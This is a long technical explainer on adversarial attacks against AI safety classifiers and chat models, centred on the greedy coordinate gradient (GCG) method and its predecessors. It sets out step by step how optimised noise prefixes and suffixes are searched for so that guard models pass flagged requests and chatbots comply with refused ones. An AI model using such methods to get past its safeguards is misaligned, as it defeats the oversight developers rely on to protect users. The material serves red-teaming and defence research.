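# Noise Prefix Attacks on AI Safety Classifiers and the Greedy Coordinate Gradient Method

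## How safety classifiers read text, and what an attack on them is

A safety classifier is a separate model that works alongside a chatbot and judges whether to block a request, a reply or both. Like any language model, it turns text into numbers, and it bases its judgment on them. A noise prefix is a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to a person, that a search program has picked to change those numbers so that the classifier passes a request it would otherwise flag. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it to make chatbots answer requests that developers had trained them to refuse, and other researchers later used it against classifiers.

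### Tokens, loss and gradients

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For each number, the model looks up an embedding, which is a long list of values. Training has adjusted these values so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. Many layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which estimate how likely each token is to come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

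An attacker can use a single number, the loss, to measure how close a model is to producing a particular output. Zou and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces a chosen target text. A target with a probability of 100% has a loss of 0, one with 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with 1% has a loss of 4.6. Their target was only an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request. A model that starts by agreeing tends to continue, and targeting a complete answer would have excluded other wordings equally useful to the attacker.

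The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the calculation, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input. Tokens can't be changed slightly, only swapped for other tokens, so the gradient gives a rough prediction of a swap's effect. Testing every swap would take too much computation, since a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single replacements. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on some of them.

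### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

Developers commonly protect a chatbot in two layers. They train the model that answers the user to refuse harmful requests, and they run safety classifiers around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the model itself resists hostile prompts with the full set of production safeguards removed, and describes the result as a measure of one layer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the other layer, smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. When they detect either, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of ending the conversation.

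*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with an output check as a formula. The main model's reply to a prompt p is f(p), and the classifier g returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other. The user receives f(p) if g(f(p)) = 0, and a fixed refusal otherwise. A string that defeats only the main model's trained refusals therefore achieves little, because the model then writes the kind of text the classifier is meant to catch. If a string defeats only an input classifier, the main model may still refuse the request. The attacker has to get past both the trained refusals and the classifier in the same exchange.

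Searching for such a string is difficult because an output classifier reads the finished reply, which the software builds by picking one token after another. Each pick is a discrete choice, and gradients can't be computed through it, so Mangaokar and colleagues found that they could not simply extend the existing search through both models. Attacking an input classifier avoids this problem because the attacker's text goes into it directly.

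Input classifiers read the request and output classifiers read the reply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), who introduced Meta's open classifier Llama Guard, argued that these are different tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the reply is harmful. Llama Guard does both tasks with the same weights but differently worded instructions. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) also has separate instructions for each task, and it receives the user's request as context when it judges a reply.

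The position of the check also affects when it can block an exchange. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) scores the reply as it grows and can halt it at the token where the score first exceeds a threshold. Anthropic bills blocked requests differently depending on whether the block came before its chatbot, Claude, began to reply or partway through the reply. A noise prefix can only affect a classifier that receives it. An input classifier reads the prefix as the attacker typed it, but an output classifier reads it only if the system supplies the request as context or the attacker gets the main model to repeat the prefix in its reply.

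### From two probabilities to a verdict

Many current safety classifiers are language models that answer a question about a text. The developer places the text inside a template with a list of forbidden content and asks for a one-word verdict. In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of the first token in the answer serves as a score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the rule. If u is the raw score of "unsafe" and s the raw score of "safe", then

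p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

and the system flags the text when p(unsafe) is at least as large as a threshold. ShieldGemma applies nearly the same formula to the tokens "Yes" and "No".

Some systems use only the written label. *DARWIN* (2026) compares six safety classifiers, which developers often call guard models. It uses the two probabilities for ShieldGemma and the written label for the other five. Wang and Li object that a written label gives the operator no threshold to adjust, which is true of the label by itself. But using only the label does not protect the classifier, because the label is a token with a probability, and anyone who has the weights can compute that probability and search for text that changes it.

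Suppose, in an invented case, that a request receives u = 2.0 and s = 0.5. The formula gives 0.82, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the request. An attacker now places five meaningless tokens in front of it and changes nothing else. The raw scores move to u = 1.1 and s = 1.9, and the probability falls to 0.31. The loss for the verdict "safe" has dropped from 1.70 to 0.37, and that drop is all the search program needs to register. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example thresholds, and the outcome depends on which of them the operator has set:

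| Text | p(unsafe) | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.82 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Five tokens, then the request | 0.31 | passed | passed | blocked |

A lower threshold makes the attacker search longer, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. Anthropic accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and moved its boundary, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests.

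Operators disagree on where to set the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) calls 0.5 the usual choice but reports that ShieldGemma and a later version of Llama Guard best balanced missed harms against false alarms near 0.1. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, with different values for requests and replies, ranging from 10% to 99%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an exchange that scores above the threshold goes to a second classifier.

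The large shift in the example is invented, but abrupt shifts are normal for these models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed test prompts from left to right and recomputed several guard models' scores along the way, and sometimes a single step moved a score across the decision boundary. Ordinary words caused those jumps, but the attacker looks for a meaningless string that has a comparable effect in the opposite direction.

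### Access, universal strings and transfer

The search an attacker can run depends on what they can see. White-box access means access to the weights, and therefore to the gradients. Anyone who downloads an open classifier has it. Black-box access means seeing only the model's responses. Mangaokar and colleagues count services that return the probabilities of the output tokens as black-box. An attacker can use those probabilities to try random swaps and keep the ones that lower the loss. A service that returns only "blocked" provides much less information to guide the search. Mangaokar and colleagues also consider attackers who cannot query the classifier and can only send prompts to the complete system.

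Such an attacker has to build the string on some other model and rely on transfer, meaning that the string also works on requests or models that were not used in the optimisation. A universal string works on many requests, so the computing time needed to find it matters much less. In Mangaokar and colleagues' strict definition, it makes the classifier label any text that follows it "harmless". In practice, searches optimise the string over only a sample of texts, and careful experiments then test it on others. Zou and colleagues tuned one string on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta. It worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones.

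Optimised strings differ from most jailbreaks. A jailbreak is any input that makes a main model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Many are written in ordinary language and invent a scenario or role in which the harmful answer seems to belong, so a reader can usually see how they are meant to work. Reading an optimised string doesn't reveal how it works, and the string can leave the request unchanged and fully visible to the classifier.

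The methods also differ in how much human ingenuity and computing they need. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test with 100 harmful requests, compared several of them on Vicuna, an open chatbot. A popular role-play template succeeded on 90% of the requests with Vicuna. It succeeded on none with Llama-2, and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had already patched those two models against it. PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, reached 69% on Vicuna with an average of 34 queries. GCG, which needs little human ingenuity but a great deal of computing, reached 80% with 256,000 queries per request.

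### Attack success rate and the choice of judge

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which an attack produces the intended result. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which replies count as successes.

The judge that needs the least computation is a search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and counts a reply as a success if it contains none of them, has at least ten characters and does not open with an error message or a provider's block message. This method takes almost no computation and gives the same answer every time, which made it practical for about 215,000 replies. However, it wrongly counts evasive or nonsensical replies as successes, and replies that apologise and then comply as failures.

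The usual alternative is a language model that reads the request and the reply together. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 decides whether the reply is a coherent and substantive answer, so a rambling reply fails even if it contains no refusal. Chao and colleagues compared both kinds of judge with the majority vote of three experts on 300 exchanges. The phrase search agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases and wrongly reported a success in 64.2% of the cases where the experts saw none. For Llama-3-70B, an open model given a suitable instruction, the figures were 90.7% and 11.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the phrase search, because 100 of the exchanges were harmless, and a helpful answer to a harmless request contains no refusal.

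Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, removed that difficulty. They collected 330 replies to attacks on GPT-4o mini, all without phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had people mark which ones answered the harmful question completely. Their published error figures make it possible to work out what success rate each judge would have reported for the same replies:

| Judge | Replies counted as successes |
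|---|---|
| Search for the excluded refusal phrases | 100% |
| Model judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark | 92% |
| Fine-tuned classifier from the HarmBench benchmark | 35% |
| Human labels | 22% |
| Phrase search followed by Llama Guard | 0% |

Part of this spread comes from different definitions of success. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer, while the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) count partial compliance as harmful. Even with that looser standard, the four model judges in its audit of 6,642 labelled replies did little better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the result applies to hard cases and does not contradict the 90.7% that Chao and colleagues measured on a broader mix. But a reported success rate depends on those hard cases. Judges can become less accurate still when the attack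 uses a judge's score in its search. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the judges separated harmful from harmless text somewhat better than chance after plain GCG, but slightly worse than chance after a GCG variant of this kind.

Published success rates for the same method can therefore differ widely. Using a separate string for each request, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in Zou and colleagues' tests and on 3% in Chao and colleagues' tests. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

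When an attack targets only the classifier, its success rate is the share of previously flagged requests that pass once the string is added. Measuring this does not require judging the main model's replies, because the classifier's output shows whether the string worked. The rate does not measure how many of those requests the main model then answers, so it is not comparable with a success rate for the whole system.

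## Gradient-guided attacks on text before 2023

The search methods behind noise prefixes began as attacks on classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) traces such attacks back to 2004, when they targeted simple spam filters. It also mentions an earlier attack on a safety classifier, Google's Perspective, which rates the toxicity of online comments. In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues drastically changed its scores by putting spaces or dots between letters. Attacks on neural networks still mostly targeted image classifiers when Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted them to networks that process a sequence one item at a time.

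### Why images were easier to attack than text

An image is a grid of pixel values, and an attacker can change each value by a tiny amount. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step is small enough that the gradient predicts its effect well. Together, the steps can change the classifier's output while the image looks almost the same to a person.

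Text doesn't allow such steps, since a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) points to a second difficulty, that text has no simple measure of how much an edit changes it. Inserting the single word "not", for example, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This mattered to early attackers because they wanted the altered text to keep its meaning for human readers. A noise prefix mostly avoids the problem, since it leaves the request intact.

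As a result, Guo and colleagues write, text attacks were weaker than image attacks. The strongest earlier text attack they knew of cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 94.2% to 10.6%, while image attacks could consistently reduce accuracy to zero. BERT is a Google language model that developers often adapt into classifiers.

### HotFlip's estimate

HotFlip uses the gradient to predict what a complete swap would do. Suppose a position in the text holds token a, with embedding e_a, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to that embedding. For a small move d, calculus gives

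L(e_a + d) ≈ L(e_a) + g · d

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Replacing token a with token b is the move d = e_b − e_a, so

change in loss ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every possible token (in their main experiments, every character), with 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. A swap changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. The model multiplies the one-hot vector by its embedding table to get the embedding, so the derivative for b equals g · e_b, and the two versions agree.

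One run of the model and one gradient computation give g for every position in the text. After that, scoring each possible swap takes only a short multiplication. HotFlip looked for swaps that raise the loss for the correct label, while an attacker who wants a particular label looks for swaps that lower that label's loss.

In an invented example where embeddings have two numbers, the current token has the embedding (1.0, 0.0), the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and the loss for the label the attacker wants is 1.70.

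| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1.0, 2.0) | −1.2 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| B | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.8 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 | 1.40 | 1.45 |

For A, the estimate is 0.4 × (−2.0) + (−0.2) × 2.0 = −1.2. This ranks A first, but running the model shows that A would raise the loss and that B is the best choice. A's embedding is the farthest from the current one, and the gradient is a reliable guide to the loss only near the current embedding.

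HotFlip ranked changes by their estimated effect. It recomputed the gradient after each change and used beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that processed news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. In one article, changing a single letter of the word "mood" switched the classifier's answer from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy was only slightly lower on the altered text, falling from 87.49% to 85.71%.

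Whole words were harder to attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the sentence would probably keep its meaning. Under these rules, they could change the classifier's label with one or two replacements in only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added words to a text instead of replacing any. They searched for a universal adversarial trigger, a short string that makes a model give a chosen answer when placed in front of any text from a dataset. The search minimised the average loss L(y, f(trigger + t)) over the texts t, where f is the model and y is the chosen answer.

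The search starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model with the shortlisted words, keeps the sequences with the lowest loss and moves on to another batch.

In their main test on a classifier, Wallace and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They tuned the triggers on one set of reviews and measured accuracy on another. They barred words that express sentiment, because a trigger such as "awful" could change the label for a legitimate reason. Adding three unrelated words to the start of every positive review reduced the network's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. A different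 three-word trigger reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

Some triggers worked because of flaws in the training data. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one negative pronoun to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where that sentence did follow from the first, including for a model they had not used in the search. The pronoun was strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so the models had learned to use it as a shortcut. Words the researchers picked by counting such associations, without gradients, lowered one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%. These associations explained much less of the triggers' success against question-answering models.

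The method also worked on GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019. A string of six tokens, tuned on about thirty racist statements, led the smallest version of GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the string did not have to overcome a trained refusal.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes triggers of this kind as ungrammatical and detectable with simple heuristics, and aims to find more natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported successful triggers that looked natural to people.

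### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search for a harmless purpose, to measure what a language model had learned in its original training without training it further. The models it tested filled in a missing word, so a film review followed by a few extra tokens and a blank could serve as a sentiment test. AutoPrompt searched for the extra tokens that made the right answers most likely.

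At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position in the string and uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising tokens for it, with k set to 10 or 100 in the sentiment tests. It then runs the model with each token and keeps the best one. The resulting prompts looked like gibberish but worked better than a sensible sentence the researchers wrote by hand. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, labelled 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with an AutoPrompt string and 85.2% with the handwritten prompt. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

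These results showed that meaningless strings could steer a general language model towards a task, and that the same search could be used for any goal, given a suitable loss. Shin and colleagues called the method "sometimes brittle" because it searches greedily through a very large number of possible phrases. A greedy search takes the best available step each time, so it can miss a string that requires making two swaps at once.

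### Turning tokens into continuous values

Other researchers tried to make text adjustable in small steps, as images are. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a probabilistic framework for attacks on discrete data. Guo and colleagues developed the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which searches for a set of probabilities instead of a single text. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V, it stores an n × V table of adjustable numbers, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities for one position. If a position has a 70% chance of token a and a 30% chance of token b, its mixed embedding is 0.7e_a + 0.3e_b. The attacker can change these proportions gradually by following the gradient, as with pixels.

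A plain mixture can behave differently from any real token. GBDA therefore adds random noise to the table and applies a modified softmax, the Gumbel-softmax, whose output gets closer to a single token as a temperature setting falls. Its loss also penalizes unnatural wording and changes in meaning. After the search, the attacker samples up to 100 real texts from the probabilities, stopping when one fools the classifier. On news topics, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, making the attack nearly as effective as those on images. However, most of the original text stayed in place, and any wrong label counted as a success.

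*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that keeps a list of continuous embeddings. At each step, PEZ finds the real token nearest to each embedding, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous embeddings. Earlier methods moved the embeddings back onto real tokens after every step, so a small step could leave them where they had started. PEZ lets small steps accumulate until a different token becomes the nearest.

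Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators and to improve text classification. In classifying film reviews, GPT-2 Large reached about 88% accuracy with PEZ prompts and 93% with continuous prompts that did not have to correspond to real tokens. They also tested a simple safety filter. The image service Midjourney had banned the word "Afghan" over a copyright problem with a famous photograph. A PEZ prompt without that word reproduced the image, and new prompts still did so after further words were banned.

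### ARCA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) returned to swapping real tokens. Its method, ARCA, can search for a prompt and an output together, for example a harmless phrase about a celebrity that GPT-2 completes with an insult. ARCA also changed the estimate. The gradient for an output token leaves out how likely that token is after the preceding text, so ARCA computes this part exactly. For the rest, it places several random tokens in the position and averages their gradients. Jones and colleagues expected the average to describe the loss better across large distances, where a single gradient can favour a swap like A in the table.

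The averaging helped in a test where each method had to find a prompt that GPT-2 would complete with a specified three-token toxic phrase. Among the phrases that at least one run could produce, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. When Jones and colleagues used a neural toxicity classifier to score the outputs, the search found texts that fooled the classifier instead of the behaviour they wanted, so they switched to adding up separate toxicity scores for the individual tokens.

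### Why these methods seldom broke chat models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested ARCA and GBDA on chat models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. The attacks could choose up to 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a specified toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens. The researchers compared GPT-2, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse, and Vicuna, which they treated as safety-trained.

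| Model | ARCA, string before the question | ARCA, string after it | GBDA, string before the question | GBDA, string after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The chat format accounts for part of the difficulty. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker choose the tokens immediately before the model's output, but chat software adds its own marker after the user's message, so the string has to influence the reply from farther away. Making a model produce particular words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is also harder than fooling a two-label classifier, whose output changes as soon as one score overtakes the other. The low figures for Vicuna are therefore weak evidence of how well a safety classifier would withstand the same search.

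These results did not show that Vicuna was robust either. Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 for which they had already found a string that produced the required output, by trying up to a million strings. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. At least on GPT-2, where brute force was feasible, the searches were missing solutions that existed.

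Attacks through images also suggested that a better search would find text attacks that work. Carlini and colleagues optimised the pixels of images given to four chat models and made the models produce the toxic text every time. An image can create embeddings that no token has, so this result does not prove that a text string with the same effect exists, and they presented the idea as a conjecture.

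Success also depended on the target text. When Zou and colleagues targeted only an opening phrase agreeing to the request, AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, close to GCG's 99%, while PEZ succeeded on 11% and GBDA on 4%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt's success rate was 45%. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had helped show how weak the earlier searches were, also helped develop GCG.

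## The greedy coordinate gradient method step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) applies AutoPrompt's search, which uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then tests them exactly, to a chat model trained to refuse. Similar versions of every part already existed, and Zou and colleagues credited their results to how they combined the parts. The "coordinate" is one position in the string.

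In the basic setting, the attacker has the model's weights and a request that the model refuses. Chat software wraps the user's message in a fixed template, with the developer's instructions before it and a marker for the start of the reply after it. The attacker can't change the template and chooses not to change the request. The search changes only the suffix, a string of tokens after the request that starts as filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) places the string before the request and keeps the rest of the method, so the same steps also produce a noise prefix.

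### The objective

The target text is an opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, for example "Sure, here is" followed by a description of what the user asked for. Let x be the complete input, including the template, the request and the string, and let t_1 to t_H be the tokens of the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

L(x) = −log p(t_1, …, t_H | x)

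The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. The loss is therefore a sum with one term per token:

L(x) = −log p(t_1 | x) − log p(t_2 | x, t_1) − … − log p(t_H | x, t_1, …, t_{H−1})

To test a string, the software adds the target to the end of the input, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each target token. Because the model doesn't have to write a reply, each test takes only one run, however long the eventual reply would be.

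Suppose the target has three tokens. Without the string, the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, so the loss is 7.12, and the first token accounts for 6.91 of it. A string that raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged cuts the loss to 0.90. The string only had to change how the reply begins, because the model was already likely to continue the sentence once it had begun to agree.

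Real chat models seem to behave similarly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training works mainly by promoting a short run of refusal tokens at the start of a reply, and that affirmative targets exploit this. It also describes prefilling attacks, in which an attacker who controls the software writes the first few tokens of the reply and lets the model continue. An attacker using GCG seeks the same result by changing only the user's message.

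A complete answer would be a worse target than an agreeing opening because it would rule out other useful wordings and fit only one request. An attacker can write an agreeing opening for any request, and so can search for a string that works on many. To target a complete answer, the attacker would also need to have the harmful answer already.

Targeting only the first token has the opposite problem, because a string could make "Sure" likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues included the request in the target to keep the reply on topic. Carlini and colleagues had found that targeting the first token was enough in many of their image-based attacks, where the attacker has finer control over the input.

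The loss still measures only the opening of the reply. A model can agree and then not follow through, or give a useless or wrong answer, without affecting the loss. The attacker therefore has to generate a reply and judge it separately.

### One iteration

Each iteration first runs the model on the current string and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position. These gradients form a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss from replacing token a with token b is the entry for b minus the entry for a. Since a is the same throughout a row, the search can rank the replacements at that position by the entry for b alone.

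For each position, GCG shortlists the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are predicted to lower the loss most. It then creates B candidates. For each one, it copies the current string, picks a position at random, and replaces the token there with one drawn uniformly at random from that position's shortlist.

The software runs the model on all B candidates and computes their exact losses. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current string, and the next iteration computes a new gradient. The published algorithm does not compare the candidates with the old string. GCG adopts the best candidate even if all of them have a higher loss than the old string, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

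In an invented example, the string has four tokens and a loss of 2.10, k is 2, and the search draws four candidates from the eight shortlisted swaps:

| Position | New token | Estimated change | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | −0.9 | 2.31 |
| 2 | Q | −0.3 | 1.98 |
| 4 | R | −0.5 | 1.64 |
| 4 | S | −0.7 | 2.05 |

GCG puts R in position 4 because it has the lowest exact loss, although the gradient favoured P and S.

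The search needs those exact tests because the gradient estimate often misranks swaps. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which used this kind of estimate to attack document search, compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true ranking. The gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined GCG's estimate while searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among candidates drawn from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, useful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimate was also too low for some helpful tokens, many of them punctuation and formatting.

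Neither experiment involved making a model comply with a harmful request, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the results suggest why GCG keeps a long shortlist and samples from all of it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a related search to find tokens that models handle badly, likewise says that AutoPrompt and GCG rely on large batches of tests to make up for inaccurate gradients.

### Searching every position at once

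AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step. GCG shortlists tokens for every position and compares swaps at different positions in the same batch. Zou and colleagues present this as the one difference between the two search algorithms and call it "seemingly minor". In the example above, AutoPrompt might have been working on position 1, where none of its four tests could have found R.

*GlitchMiner* also notes that AutoPrompt uses gradients with respect to embeddings, while GCG uses gradients with respect to one-hot vectors. For the same string and loss, both versions rank the tokens identically because the two forms of HotFlip's estimate are equivalent, contrary to *GlitchMiner*'s claim that AutoPrompt's version is more accurate.

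Searching one position at a time can also waste steps. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* describes a search that picks a position at random and finds no improvement there. If the next random pick is the same position, the search tests the same candidates again, because the string has not changed. With a two-token string, this happens half the time.

Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 tests per step, and these tests account for most of the computing, so the two methods used nearly equal compute. But AutoPrompt may have tested fewer different swaps. It draws all its candidates for a step from one position, and with k = 256 for both methods, that position has only 256 shortlisted tokens. If they applied the settings literally, AutoPrompt repeated at least half its tests, while GCG, which drew its 512 candidates from all positions, would have repeated only about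 5%. Part of GCG's advantage could therefore come from these settings.

### The amount of work

Zou and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. With an assumed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single swaps | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Shortlisted swaps | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
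| Candidates tested per step | set by the attacker | 512 |
| Candidates tested in a full run | 512 × 500 | 256,000 |

Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. Testing all of them at every step would take 320 million runs of the model in total, instead of 256,000. Zou and colleagues report that this kind of exhaustive search typically performs well but is impractical in most settings. Even an exhaustive search of single swaps would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, because 20 positions and 32,000 tokens allow about 10^90 of them.

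GCG's running time depends on the model, the hardware and the code. *AutoDAN* (2023) timed GCG on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A step took 3.4 seconds for Llama-2-7B, 4.4 seconds for Vicuna-7B and 7.5 seconds for Vicuna-13B, so 500 steps would take about 28, 37 and 63 minutes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours per request for the original code on A100 and A6000 chips.

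Newer hardware and software have made the search much faster. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), a step against Llama 3 with 512 candidates took about 1.3 seconds on an Nvidia H100. At that speed, 500 steps take about 11 minutes, and anyone able to rent an H100 can run the attack. The code saved time by storing the model's calculations for the text before the string, since that text is the same for every candidate.

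One run may not be enough, because the result depends on the starting string and on which candidates the search draws. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting strings on 50 features, most of them difficult. Results from the same start often differed widely, with a median gap between the best and worst of 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by the model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. An unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence that no effective string exists, and an attacker can try again.

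### One string for many requests

To find a universal string, GCG uses a sample of requests and gives each its own target opening. If x_j is the jth request and s is the string, the search minimises

L_1(x_1 + s) + L_2(x_2 + s) + … + L_m(x_m + s)

where the plus sign inside the brackets means placing the string after the request. At each step, GCG computes a gradient table for every request and adds the tables together to make one shortlist. Before adding them, it limits the size of each gradient, which prevents a single request from dominating the sum. It then tests each candidate with all the requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. A swap that helps greatly with one request but harms several others can lose to a swap that helps a little with all of them.

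The search begins with one request. Each time the string succeeds on all the current requests, GCG adds another and continues from the same string. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using all the requests from the start, probably because a meaningless string succeeds on none of them and 25 noisy gradients can favour different swaps. A string that already works on one request gives the search a better starting point for the next.

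Adding requests gradually also reduces computation. Every candidate needs one run of the model per request, so the time per step grows in proportion to the number of requests, as the measurements in *AutoDAN* confirm. The search would need 6.4 million runs if it used all 25 requests for 500 steps, but it needs fewer because the early steps use fewer requests.

The same sum can include the losses of several models. If the models share a vocabulary, their gradient tables have the same columns, and GCG can add the tables directly. Zou and colleagues did this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and in another run added two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. Methods that adjust continuous embeddings can't combine models so easily, because each model has its own embeddings. Zou and colleagues used the multi-model strings to attack chatbots whose weights they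 did not have.

A string tuned on one request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports on 1,200 GCG strings made for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each was tuned on a single request, and most also worked on some others.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues built a test set, AdvBench, with two parts. One contains 500 harmful texts of 3 to 44 tokens, averaging 16, and the attack succeeds only if the model reproduces a text exactly. The other contains 500 harmful requests, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes had to judge. The researchers wrote 100 texts and 50 requests and gave them as examples to an uncensored version of Vicuna, which generated the entries.

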